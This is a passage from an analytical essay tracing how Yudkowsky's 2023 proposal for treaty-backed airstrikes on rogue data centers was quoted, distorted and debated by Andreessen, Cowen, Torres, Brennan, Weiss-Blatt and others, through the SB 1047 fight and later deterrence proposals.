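2. Extreme precautions may require violence on a large scale, up to nuclear war.
3. So society should reject the claim that AI may cause extinction.

He took the violence as permission to question people's motives, and concluded that their "extreme beliefs should not determine the future of laws and society". He did not state the third line in those words, and he had separate reasons, discussed below, for thinking the danger unreal. But a reader who accepts the cult diagnosis has little reason to keep weighing the danger, so the violence does much to persuade that reader of the third line without his having to argue for it.

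In the first step of his argument, Andreessen linked to the precautionary principle, the idea that people should act against a possible harm before anyone has proved it. Yudkowsky didn't argue from that principle, because he called extinction the most likely result, which is a claim about probability and is false if he has the probability wrong. Andreessen's description better fits people like the LessWrong user who put the risk at 5 or 10% and still wanted states to treat AI like nuclear weapons.

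The second step of Andreessen's argument ignores the harm that precautions could do. Anyone who is cautious about every possible catastrophe has to be cautious about nuclear war as well. Yudkowsky supported an airstrike only because he also believed that one cluster outside the ban could kill everyone, that destroying it would remove the danger, and that the war this might start would be less bad. People can believe in the risk and reject any of these claims. His opponent on LessWrong put the risk over the century above 10% and still opposed the strikes. Andreessen's argument is stronger against those who want a permanent worldwide ban, because they have to say what happens to a country that refuses, and Yudkowsky himself insisted that the answer was force.

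The third step doesn't follow even if the first two hold. A remedy can be repugnant while the danger is real, and Solana's newsletter contains an example. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. As Solana tells it, Arthur Compton argued that even a tiny chance of this justified stopping the work. Stopping in the middle of a world war might have been disastrous, but that had no bearing on whether the air would burn, which the physicists had to calculate.

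A stricter version of the argument is valid. If the risk of extinction entailed that states should bomb data centers, and they certainly shouldn't, then there would be no such risk. But the second step doesn't establish that entailment, because Yudkowsky's conclusion also depends on other beliefs, such as his confidence that a strike would work. A person who is sure that the bombing would be wrong can give up one of those beliefs instead.

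Andreessen's argument against the danger has to be judged separately from Yudkowsky's comments about airstrikes. He called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error" because AI is mathematics and code, isn't alive, and has no more wants than a toaster. But the danger Yudkowsky described does not require a system to be alive or to hate people. Jacobs also noticed that Andreessen describes AI as mere code when he discusses its dangers but as "infinitely compassionate" when he discusses its benefits as a tutor.

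Andreessen added that people build, own and control these machines. In a reply to the essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that the engineers who built Chernobyl did not want it to melt down. He also stressed that AI, unlike a toaster, may become more powerful than any human. The Chernobyl example shows that human ownership doesn't guarantee safety, but it doesn't show that AI is dangerous. One of Andreessen's defenders replied to Patel that nuclear bombs exist and viruses can demonstrably replicate out of control, whereas a machine with a mind of its own exists only in fiction. He thought regulating AI on that basis was like regulating lasers in case somebody built one that could cut through the Earth's core.

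### How much weight the forecast has to bear

Andreessen also asked what would test the hypothesis, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that the danger zone was near. These are good questions, and they make the airstrike proposal relevant again. The proposal can't show that the forecast is false, but it shows how much the forecaster would risk on it.

The day after the Time essay, the economist Tyler Cowen responded on his blog, Marginal Revolution. In *Thursday assorted links* (2023), he found the call for violence unsurprising and granted that Yudkowsky was at least consistent. But he wanted readers to take "first and foremost a historical perspective" on a call for violence that rested on an abstract argument few people accepted. He didn't spell out the history there, but many people have justified bloodshed with long chains of reasoning about a future disaster. Some of that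 reasoning was wrong, and nobody could undo the killing afterward. It seems reasonable to ask for better evidence as the remedy becomes more destructive.

The case for an airstrike on a data center depends on how likely the data center is to kill everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strike carries a 2% chance of a nuclear war that kills four billion people, which is 80 million expected deaths. If the data center has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth, and the strike would remove that danger completely, it would also prevent 80 million expected deaths, and the two sides balance. At 90%, the strike would prevent 7.2 billion expected deaths, and the case for it looks overwhelming. At 0.1%, it would cause ten times as many expected deaths as it prevents. No one has measured this probability, and people who have thought hard about it give very different estimates.

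Yudkowsky's supporters can answer that the uncertainty applies to both sides, since the companies building these systems can't show that the probability is low. They can also say that evidence strong enough to convince Cowen might arrive only with the disaster itself. That is a reason to act before there is proof, but it applies equally to any forecast of a catastrophe that leaves no survivors, including bad forecasts, so it can't be used to decide how much violence this one justifies.

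Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor was also based on a forecast. But physicists agreed on how a reactor can help a country make a bomb, and the dispute was over what Iraq intended and how soon it could succeed. With AI, researchers disagree about the mechanism itself. Cowen's objection depends on this difference and is a stronger argument against the airstrike than anything in Andreessen's passage on cults.

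Cowen also objected on practical grounds that a halt would raise tensions and strengthen the case for America to extend its lead. He thought it was too late to stop AI development, since countries besides the US and China were involved, the cost of building large systems was no longer obviously prohibitive, and open-source developers were giving models away. In his view, no abstract argument with many steps would change that. If he was right, the coalition would face many possible sites instead of one rogue data center, and the airstrike would do less good for the same risk. Yudkowsky would reply by pointing to the other measures on his list, particularly tracking every GPU sold.

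### From the manifesto to 2026

Andreessen returned to the subject in October 2023 with "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", a text of about 5,000 words that Fortune (2023) described as a sequel taking the themes of the June essay to new extremes. He named "existential risk" as one of the labels of a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology, alongside "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety". The passages on AI and its enemies that Axios and 404 Media quoted do not mention airstrikes or data centers. That may be because his target had become much wider and included people, such as corporate sustainability officers, who could not be accused of wanting to bomb anything.

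Marc Andreessen had accused the other side of calling for violence in June, but he now accused it of causing deaths by delay instead. According to 404 Media, he argued that impeding the development of AI "is a form of murder", since AI could prevent deaths from causes such as car crashes and pandemics. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that he would have made a powerful case that slowing innovation is riskier than innovating if he had not gone on to list his enemies.

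Andreessen's murder charge also rests on a forecast, that future systems will save lives. By Solana's test of sincerity, Andreessen should be attacking regulators, but no sensible reader would conclude that he wants this or that he doesn't mean what he wrote. He said that his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people. Yudkowsky's defenders likewise say that a grave warning does not invite private violence. The comparison is limited because Yudkowsky did propose that states use bombs, and Andreessen proposed nothing similar.

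Both of Andreessen's texts circulated widely among accelerationists. Robert Wright, in his NonZero Newsletter, called them motivational texts for that camp and thought they were influential, though he complained about their sweeping assertions. The camp's best-known faction is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which the physicist Guillaume Verdon promoted online under the name Beff Jezos.

Vivek Haldar made a similar argument in *AI doomers will doom us*, a video script that opens by saying "AI doomers" want to start blowing things up. He wrote that Yudkowsky "blithely advocates airstriking datacenters" that might be training an AGI, even at the risk of a nuclear exchange. Haldar kept the airstrikes and the nuclear risk, and he described the target more accurately than most, since "might be training an AGI" excludes some data centers. But he left out the treaty, the role of states, and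 the detail that the target would be in a country outside the agreement. He also added "blithely", which is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky calling his proposal a horrible last resort.

Haldar objected that Yudkowsky would doom humanity "for real" to prevent a doom that is only theoretical. But the airstrike would create a risk of nuclear war, so both dooms are possibilities, and the question is which is likelier and which is worse. Still, Haldar noticed something that Andreessen's cult passage obscures. People know that nuclear weapons work, so a policy that makes their use more likely needs a better defense than a sophisticated argument.

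Andreessen was still discussing accelerationism two years later, in a podcast that his firm reposted in August 2025. The firm's summary of *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025) lists the roots of e/acc in thermodynamics, the claim that AI is best understood as code, and a comparison between AI fears and older debates over nuclear technology, but does not mention airstrikes. He evidently didn't need them to make the case for going faster, and in the June 2023 essay he had used them only to explain why some people disagreed with him.

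The phrase became common again in April 2026, in an even more reduced form. In *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs*, Shapira interviewed the short seller Steven Balik, whose newsletter is popular with Silicon Valley investors. Balik said of Yudkowsky that "he's calling for bombing stuff". Of the six parts, this version keeps only the means, and it replaces the data center with "stuff". When Shapira objected, Balik fell back on the narrower claim that Yudkowsky mentions airstrikes, which is true.

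## Use by critics of TESCREAL

Solana and Andreessen saw the airstrikes as separating people who fear AI from people who want to build it. The philosopher Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher whom Solana had criticized for listing Yudkowsky among the men driving the AI race, consider the two sides one group. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a family of beliefs they regard as common in Silicon Valley, and they place both Yudkowsky and Andreessen in it. For a critic who accepts that grouping, the airstrike sentence counts against everyone in it, including Andreessen.

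In the *Asterisk* article *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan describes the movements that make up the acronym. Transhumanists want to use technology to give people longer lives and new abilities. Extropians and cosmists, whose views are nearly the same, want humanity to settle space and create many kinds of posthuman minds. Singularitarians expect people to build a superhuman intelligence in the medium term. Rationalists here are the community around Yudkowsky that tries to reason better, and effective altruists use evidence to try to do as much good as they can. Longtermists hold that the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

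According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres and Gebru coined the acronym while Torres was curating a series of articles on eugenics for the site. Their joint paper appeared in First Monday in 2024. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page on which Gebru's research institute introduces the paper, describes it as explaining how artificial general intelligence (AGI) became a dominant goal in the field. Gebru and Torres trace the moral outlook behind that goal to Anglo-American eugenics. Anuja Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, likewise starts from the many organizations that aim to build AGI. An argument about why people want to build AGI doesn't need the airstrike sentence, because its author wants them to stop. The sentence matters to a different claim, which Torres has made alone, that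 the beliefs could lead people to do terrible things.

### Torres's argument

Torres made that case in *Before It's Too Late, Buddy*, published in Truthdig in 2023. They had spent about a decade defending longtermism in academic articles before deciding, in 2019, that its wide acceptance would be a catastrophe. A calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried them. Bostrom defines an existential risk as the risk of something that would permanently cut off humanity's future potential. He argued in 2013 that even a tiny reduction in this risk may be worth more than saving billions of people now alive, because the future might contain an astronomical number of happy lives, many of them digital.

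Torres first saw where this reasoning could lead in a book by the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström. In Häggström's example, the CIA tells the president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. A president who took Bostrom's arithmetic literally might order a nuclear assault that kills everyone in Germany.

Torres writes that for years nobody in the movement called for anything of the kind, until Yudkowsky's Time essay. Torres takes Yudkowsky to argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, whereas an all-out nuclear war probably would not. On this reading, countries should therefore sign a treaty that permits military strikes on countries that might be developing AGI, even at the risk of a full nuclear exchange. Yudkowsky did not discuss in the essay how many people would survive a nuclear war, so Torres inferred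 the premise about survivors. The inference is fair, because Yudkowsky could hardly have ranked the two disasters as he did without believing something like it.

Up to this point, Torres's paraphrase is more accurate than most in the press. It includes state action, a treaty, and the nuclear risk. Torres also concedes, as Andreessen did not, that Yudkowsky ruled out a nuclear first strike. But the paraphrase omits that the target is a single data center in a country outside the agreement. Torres also changes the purpose of the strike, relying on something Yudkowsky wrote elsewhere.

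### The remark about the stars

Three days after the essay appeared, someone on Twitter pointed out that Yudkowsky had alluded to nuclear risk, and asked him how many people "are allowed to die to prevent AGI". He answered that enough people should survive, living close enough together, to form a population able to reproduce, "with room to spare", and that they should have a sustainable food supply. As long as that was true, he wrote, "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday."

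Torres used this to calculate a death toll. Estimates of the smallest viable population range from about 150 to 40,000 people, and subtracting 40,000 from a world population of 8,054,000,000 leaves 8,053,960,000. Torres concluded that, in Yudkowsky's view, over eight billion deaths should be "allowed" so that humanity might one day reach the stars.

Torres's account changes Yudkowsky's remark in several ways. The word "allowed" came from the questioner. Yudkowsky named the worst loss he thought humanity could recover from, but Torres reports it as a loss Yudkowsky recommends. Torres got the figure of eight billion deaths by subtracting the number of survivors from the world population, not by estimating how many people a war over a data center would kill. The subtraction also ignores the margin Yudkowsky wanted above the minimum, though wanting a few hundred thousand survivors instead of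 40,000 is unlikely to improve many readers' opinion of him.

Yudkowsky deleted the tweet. According to a commenter on LessWrong, he worried that some people would take it as support for a nuclear first strike, a reading he had rejected the day before in his second addendum. That explanation doesn't imply that he had changed his mind. The same commenter had seen no evidence that he wanted a first strike, but thought it fair to conclude from the tweet that he would accept nuclear devastation to prevent AGI.

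Yudkowsky was answering many such questions at the time, and he joked that he would lose his magic powers if he ever failed to answer an absurd hypothetical honestly. The sympathetic LessWrong commentator who would have left the two most-quoted sentences out of the essay thought at least two of Yudkowsky's answers were unwise to give, and wrong even on his own view of the danger.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo described the wider problem that week in *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* (2023). Among philosophers and on LessWrong, a person can say that one outcome is worse than another without endorsing anything. Someone can say that a child's accidental death is worse than an old person's murder, and nobody there will think they want to kill the old to protect children. In a policy debate, people who hear that some disaster is worse than a war will assume that the speaker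 would start the war to prevent it. Ngo listed reasons the speaker might not. For example, they might think it wrong to start wars, fear that endorsing one war makes others more likely, or hesitate to act alone on a belief that most people reject. He thought that people used to the first kind of conversation should spell out such reservations when they speak in public.

Ngo's distinction helps defend Yudkowsky's tweet, which answered a hypothetical question. It helps much less with the Time essay. There, Yudkowsky included the ranking of disasters in a list of things governments should do and asked diplomats to announce it, so he can't say he was only comparing outcomes.

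Some of Yudkowsky's defenders on LessWrong pointed out that nuclear powers already threaten to destroy much of the world rather than let the other side win. One reply was that a government can threaten something it would hate to do in order to prevent something else, whereas Yudkowsky seemed to say outright that he preferred devastation to AGI. That seems right about the tweet, though his second addendum, with its warning to Russia, relies on deterrence.

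### For whose sake

In the essay, Yudkowsky argues for the ban on the grounds that everyone alive would otherwise die. The TIME version doesn't mention settling space or the unborn. He writes about his partner's daughter Nina, who had just lost her first tooth and whom the couple did not expect to grow up, and he closes with children "who did not choose this". He does mention digital minds, which fill Torres's picture of the TESCREAL utopia, but his concern is that companies might create conscious ones by accident and then own them. He thinks this would be wrong and gives it as another reason to stop.

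The text of the essay therefore doesn't support Torres's account of the motive. The policy might still make sense only for someone who gives great weight to future people, and the essay and the tweet differ on this point.

If a strike on a data center has a 2% chance of starting a war that kills four billion people, its expected death toll is 80 million. That is about the same as the expected toll from a data center with a 1% chance of killing everyone now alive. Someone who thinks the danger is far above 1%, and that the strike would remove it, can therefore support the strike without considering future generations. Their support would depend on beliefs about AI and war, which may be badly wrong.

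The figures in Häggström's example are very different. A one-in-a-million chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and the president would kill more than 80 million Germans to prevent them. The expected loss could exceed that toll only if it included an enormous number of future lives. Torres calls the German scenario "eerily similar" to what Yudkowsky advocates, but Yudkowsky proposed a conventional strike on a known building, against a danger he considered close to certain. In both cases a government would risk or cause mass death to prevent extinction, which is disturbing, but this resemblance doesn't show that Yudkowsky reasons as the president does.

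Haldar, who accused Yudkowsky of "blithely" advocating airstrikes, makes the same mistake in a cruder form. He asked what a billion sacrifices are compared with the 10^58 minds that might exist in the future, and attributed this reasoning to the "Bostrom-Yudkowsky camp". If 10^58 minds were at stake, a chance of extinction far smaller than one in a million would justify the sacrifice. Yudkowsky would then not have needed to claim that everyone will probably die, yet he spent most of the essay arguing that.

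The tweet is more favorable to Torres. If AGI had a 99% chance of killing everyone, building it would still leave about 80 million people alive on average, two thousand times as many as a war with 40,000 survivors. Someone who counts only the living should prefer that war to AGI only if humanity's chance of surviving AGI is below roughly one in 200,000. Yudkowsky put that chance at 0% in 2022, which might justify his preference on those terms, but in the essay he called extinction the "most likely result", and hardly anyone else has claimed to be that sure. A person with ordinary doubts who accepts the tweet must care about something besides the number of living people who survive. The tweet also requires that the survivors be able to have children, which would be unnecessary if only the living mattered.

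Torres is right that the tweet gives weight to future people and that Yudkowsky would accept billions of deaths rather than extinction. Many people with no interest in space would also think human extinction is worse than a disaster that some people survive. One sentence is not enough to establish whether reaching the stars was Yudkowsky's reason or a phrase added for effect at the end of a grim answer.

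Torres also asks why it should matter that Yudkowsky opposes a nuclear first strike if the result is a nuclear war anyway. The distinction affects how likely a nuclear war is, since a conventional strike may not bring retaliation, and Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor brought none. It makes less difference to who is responsible if war follows. Yudkowsky wrote in his first addendum that threatening force is not very distinct, morally, from using it, and someone who thinks that can't blame a foreseeable war entirely on the country that uses nuclear weapons first.

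### Plans, jokes and hypotheticals

Torres gave other evidence that talk of violence was becoming normal, some of which bears on Yudkowsky's distinction between state force and private violence. Yudkowsky was asked whether he would have supported bombing the Wuhan laboratory studying pathogens in 2019. He said there was about a 50% chance that the laboratory had killed a few million people by starting the pandemic, and that if he could bomb it secretly he probably would, "and then throw up a lot." He said that doing it publicly would not be worth the damage to his credibility on AGI.

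Yudkowsky had earlier supported an international ban on the most dangerous pathogen research, backed by police or military force, which is the same kind of proposal as the Time essay. Here, though, he imagines using force himself, in secret, and his reason for not doing it openly is strategic. His answer is not a plan, since the question gave him the benefit of hindsight and he remarked that he could think of better uses for a time machine. But it makes it harder to believe that he opposes private violence only because it is unlawful. It is also evidence against Torres's account of the motive, because he imagined saving people who were alive in 2019.

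A whistleblower also sent Torres the minutes of an invitation-only AI safety workshop held in Berkeley in late 2022. One suggestion was to "be Ted Kaczynski", who killed people with mail bombs. Others were to mail bombs to DeepMind and OpenAI, followed by "lol", and to kill all AI researchers. Participants noted that such acts could harm AI governance. Torres admits that it isn't clear how serious anyone was, and reports that MIRI was not directly involved, though Yudkowsky reportedly came to a party afterward.

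Torres holds Yudkowsky partly to blame for such talk, citing his standing among AI safety researchers and his claims about extinction. The workshop took place months before the Time essay and the tweet, so neither can have inspired the remarks recorded in the minutes. His older predictions might have, since by late 2022 he had already announced that humanity was going to lose.

### Brennan's reply

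Brennan accepts part of the TESCREAL grouping. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely and Andreessen thinks that delay kills people, yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem to a medieval peasant to have much in common. But Brennan objects that Torres infers shared beliefs from shared premises. An effective altruist may worry about AI and reject transhumanism, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of these ideas.

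The reaction to the essay on the EA Forum supports this. In the thread *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one user responded to the airstrike sentence by urging people to reject "naive utilitarianism", in which they do "crazy-sounding stuff" because a quick calculation favors it. Another user, "genuinely frightened of AGI", put the risk under 20% and called bombing Chinese data centers suicidal. Others supported the policy, so the community was divided on the sentence that Torres uses to characterize it. But the first user evidently thought that effective altruists needed the warning, which is close to the one Torres gives.

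Brennan argues that Torres treats thought experiments, including Bostrom's calculation, as plans. Moral philosophers often argue about repugnant cases, such as whether to save one child or ten embryos from a fire, to find where intuitions and principles conflict. Brennan says the idea that one should kill people for a minuscule reduction in extinction risk is a paradox that longtermist philosophers are trying to escape. Effective altruists call it "getting off the crazy train" when they stop following an argument to its conclusion.

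Brennan also admits two things that support Torres's case. The first is that effective altruists and rationalists, unlike most philosophers, act on some of these conclusions, "and there, of course, comes the danger". The second is that nobody in the movement can give a principled account of when to stop following an argument towards extreme conclusions. Torres fears that under enough pressure some of them will not stop.

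The defense fits Bostrom's papers better than it fits Yudkowsky, who proposed the airstrike as policy in a news magazine. Brennan defends that proposal by arguing that almost anything one nuclear power does to another affects the risk of nuclear war, including NATO's help for Ukraine, and that Yudkowsky's reasoning is "no different" from what policymakers have done since 1945. Governments have always traded nuclear risk against other things they care about, but the allies who arm Ukraine are helping a country defend itself. Yudkowsky wants an alliance to strike first against a state that has attacked nobody, which he himself called extraordinary. Brennan also doesn't discuss the tweet in which Yudkowsky went well beyond accepting some risk of war.

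Brennan thinks the real disagreement is over facts. Whatever their philosophy, people who believe AI might drive humanity extinct within thirty years worry about AI, and others worry more about climate change. The arithmetic supports Brennan's view for the essay, whose argument depends almost entirely on the probabilities, but not for the tweet.

The most effective part of the reply concerns Torres's own position. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and Brennan has "no idea" how anyone would enforce it without threatening some kind of military intervention. A critic mainly concerned with the harm AI companies do now could answer that a partial ban would still be worth having, since closing most of the data centers would end most of the harm. Torres can't give that answer as easily, having also written that, at the current rate of technological development,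 a global catastrophe is almost certainly a matter of time. If so, what happens in a country that refuses to stop matters a great deal, and Yudkowsky at least said what he would do about such a country.

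## Use in lobbying and policy debate

Brennan asked how anyone could enforce a moratorium without threatening force. The bills that American lawmakers debated from 2024 on would have required much less than a moratorium, and courts and state agencies would have enforced them. Some opponents still brought up the airstrike sentence. The most persistent was Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic and articles for the technology blog Techdirt. She isn't a lobbyist, but David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, has cited her research on AI safety groups. She connected the sentence to a particular bill.

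### How the sentence reached a California bill

In *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, published in Techdirt in April 2023, Weiss-Blatt gave the title of Yudkowsky's Time essay as "Be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". She wrote that "in just a few days" the debate had gone from the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause to "wait, it's not enough, so data centers should be bombed." Her version leaves out the treaty Yudkowsky proposed and the countries outside it, and a hurried reader could take the pause and the bombing for two demands of one campaign. Later in the article, she explained that Yudkowsky wrote the essay because he thought the letter was too weak. She also described the institute's mission as lobbying against extinction, misaligned AI and killer robots, and reported that Elon Musk's foundation had supplied 3.5 million euros of its 4 million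 euros in funding in 2021.

Weiss-Blatt was still using the phrase three years later, in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), a review of a documentary. She first quoted the airstrike sentence fairly accurately, as something Yudkowsky thought governments should be willing to do. By the end of the review, she accused the filmmakers of "platforming advocates for 'bombing data centers'" while the Chinese Communist Party built real infrastructure. She had named only Yudkowsky and his co-author Soares as proposing strikes, so the plural "advocates" makes two writers from one institute sound like a faction.

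Weiss-Blatt made the connection to legislation in between, in her review of 2024. She put three of Yudkowsky's demands inside one pair of quotation marks: shut down the large GPU clusters, shut down the large training runs, and be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. She left out the ceiling on computing power, the multinational agreements and the tracking of GPUs without an ellipsis. She also cut the clause about a country outside the agreement and capitalized "Be", which turns the end of a conditional sentence into an order. On the six-part check, her quotation keeps only the airstrike and the word "rogue".

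After Yudkowsky, she introduced three other people who fear AI. She followed each one's gloomiest prediction with "Next thing you know" and an account of his later work with lawmakers. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute went to the US Senate's forum on AI. Connor Leahy of the startup Conjecture spoke to the House of Lords. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and had put the probability of doom at 80%, worked with the state senator Scott Wiener on SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models.

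Weiss-Blatt did not claim that any of the three wanted airstrikes, but she listed all four under the heading "AI Panic Agents" and wrote that "they" had gone on a policy and media tour. Her readers therefore go from the airstrike to a state bill in a few paragraphs. The four share the belief that AI could kill everyone. By Weiss-Blatt's own account, Hendrycks had suggested a multinational laboratory that would buy up most of the world's GPUs. That would be a drastic change, but it is a proposal about purchasing.

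She had better evidence for her main complaint, that these groups' policies were becoming authoritarian. The Center for AI Policy wanted strict licensing, with civil and criminal liability for developers. Gladstone AI, in a report the US government had paid for, suggested jail for people who release models above a certain size. The Center for AI Safety, she wrote, had proposed banning open-source models trained with more than 10^23 arithmetic operations, a limit Meta's freely available Llama 2 had already passed. Anyone who thinks AI safety groups would give the state too much power can cite these proposals, which the groups actually made.

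In the arguments over the attacks on Altman's home, The Dossier's *AI doomers built a radical ideology* treated Yudkowsky and the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement as part of one coalition. That statement, which Altman himself signed, ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

### The campaign against SB 1047

Wiener's bill would have had the state issue safety guidelines and would have made developers liable for certain disasters that other people caused with their models. Its supporters included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, an account from the supporters' side, names three co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security Project Action. The bill contained nothing about other countries, so an opponent who wanted to bring up the airstrikes had to link them to the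 people behind it.

Opponents did criticize those people, but mostly over money. Fortune (2024) noted that Hendrycks's nonprofit received funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to effective altruism. When someone posted a list of organizations with such ties that supported the bill, Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, replied, "EA just doing EA things." An article in the newsletter From the New World complained of "Doomer billionaires" who paid the salaries of the Center for AI Safety. The article also described the bill's revisions as going from nuking Silicon Valley three times to nuking it twice, which was the critic's own metaphor for the regulation.

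The policy analyst Dean W. Ball wrote the most detailed of these attacks, *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, while the bill was before the California Assembly. It appeared in Pirate Wires, where Solana had published "Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)" the year before. The article never mentions Yudkowsky or airstrikes, though it would have been a natural place for the shorthand if that had been a standard argument against the bill. Ball called the safety groups "doomers" and said that the Center for AI Safety had drafted the bill in all but name.

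Ball also thought the liability rules would gradually kill open-source AI, because a developer who gives a model away can't control what strangers do with it. He thought people who had spent decades worrying together about AI had built an echo chamber and stood to get jobs enforcing the rules they wrote. Hendrycks had also co-founded a startup that might have sold compliance services under the bill, though after Pirate Wires reported on it, he announced that he would divest. Some of this is guilt by association too, since Ball attributed Wiener's position partly to Open Philanthropy's donations to housing groups Wiener worked with. But a co-sponsor's finances and drafting bear on a bill in a way that another man's magazine essay doesn't, and readers could check the open-source objection against the bill's text.

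Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the center's lobbying arm, told KQED that people didn't have to find "AI-terminator" scenarios plausible to support California's AI bill, because AI could also help hackers take down infrastructure or help someone design a biological weapon. He was defending the bill's supporters against the charge of believing in science fiction, and the charge of wanting violence did not come up. In Semafor's *The brewing storm over California’s AI bill*, Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, accused technology companies and investors of wanting to avoid the inconvenience of regulation. Martin Casado, who leads AI investing at Andreessen Horowitz, answered that there was a "massive public outcry" against the bill. A co-founder of the firm had written about "military airstrikes on datacenters" a year earlier.

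Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Weiss-Blatt's review of the year, which connected the airstrike sentence to the bill, appeared on 30 December, too late to have contributed to its defeat. She expected another "intense" fight over state laws in 2025, and her review gave opponents of the next bill a history they could use. Lobbyists may also have used the phrase in conversations with legislators, which leave no public record. But the published arguments against SB 1047 concerned open-source software, startups and donors.

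### Sacks and the super PAC

In November 2025, Sacks was still arguing about donors and complained of "propaganda money". Fortune (2025) reported that he had pointed to Weiss-Blatt's map of hundreds of organizations that want strict rules for advanced AI or a halt to its development. She traces much of their money to a few people in or near effective altruism, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Weiss-Blatt uses the shorthand, but Sacks, a White House official, relied on her for the list of donors.

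A shared donor is poor evidence that a group agrees with everything its donor's other grantees have said, and even weaker evidence of who might turn violent, as Weiss-Blatt's own reporting suggests. In her review of 2024, she noted that the activist groups PauseAI and Stop AI both called themselves non-violent and forbade "even joking about violence". She wanted a stronger condemnation, since a single follower could become violent. A year later, Stop AI announced that a co-founder had assaulted another member and renounced non-violence, and that it had expelled him, gone to the police and warned the AI companies. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices.

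Weiss-Blatt also found a 2024 post in which another Stop AI organizer wrote that if people treated AGI developers with precaution proportional to the danger, many "would have a bullet put through their head". That sentence is about individuals and comes much closer to a call for private violence than anything in the Time essay. She says that Stop AI, unlike most of the organizations she tracks, was a small volunteer group without money from effective altruism's billionaires. The rhetoric that worried her most therefore came from outside the network Sacks was complaining about.

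Leading the Future, a network of political committees formed in August 2025 to support AI-friendly politicians, brought far more money into the debate. Its backers included Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Fortune (2025) put its budget at $100 million. Its founders promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Weiss-Blatt's documentary review also ends by contrasting China with the advocates of bombing, but Leading the Future initially made the China argument without mentioning bombing.

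The network's first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress. According to NOTUS, he had pushed through the RAISE Act, one of the first state laws on AI safety, and the network released an ad attacking his support for regulation. But *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a supporter's post on the EA Forum, claimed that the network's attack ads leave out AI safety because the network's position is so unpopular. The two accounts conflict, and the supporter had a reason to exaggerate, but the general point is plausible. "Bomb the data centers" works on people who already know who Yudkowsky is, and most voters in a Manhattan primary probably don't, so a campaign would first have to explain a 2023 essay that Bores did not write.

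### Strikes as deterrence

In March 2025, three months after Weiss-Blatt had listed him a few paragraphs below the airstrike sentence, Hendrycks published a paper that discussed strikes on data centers. He wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) described a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, based on nuclear deterrence, in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it. If one state tried to gain a decisive lead through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps with a covert cyberattack and in the extreme case with a strike on the data center. Knowing this, no state would try. According to the paper, this already roughly described the position of the great powers.

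| | Time essay | *Superintelligence Strategy* |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | states that have joined an agreement | any rival power, on its own judgment |
| Against whom | a country outside the agreement | a state bidding for dominance through AI |
| On what condition | a ban exists, and intelligence reports a GPU cluster | a project threatens to upset the balance of power |
| By what means | airstrike | sabotage, from cyberattacks up to strikes |
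| For what purpose | to keep a worldwide ban from failing | to deter any one state from pulling ahead |
| At what accepted risk | war between states, some risk of nuclear exchange | escalation, which agreed steps are meant to limit |

The paper's scheme requires no treaty, only that rival countries monitor one another. Countries would keep developing AI, and the paper calls for the United States to compete harder while keeping dangerous systems away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

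In an online discussion of the paper among people who work on AI policy, one participant who worked in Washington was glad that it explicitly included conventional missile strikes. Officials had long said that they might answer some cyberattacks with force, and he could not see why AI policy people treated the subject as off limits. In his circles, it would be a gaffe to call something a major threat to national security and then rule out military action. Another participant explained that people had seen opponents make fun of Yudkowsky. Some had told him that Yudkowsky's mention of force was one of the worst things anyone had ever done for AI policy, and had pointed to mocking Twitter threads as proof. He believed that many would admit, if pressed, that force could be appropriate in some cases, but kept quiet to avoid the same treatment.

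This is one man's account of private conversations. If he is right, the shorthand's largest effect on policy may be that people who advise governments on AI learned from the mockery to leave enforcement out of their proposals. Yudkowsky had complained about this vagueness in his first addendum. A third participant thought the damage had faded by 2025, because so many different people were worried about AI that each could say they disagreed with Yudkowsky and present their own view.

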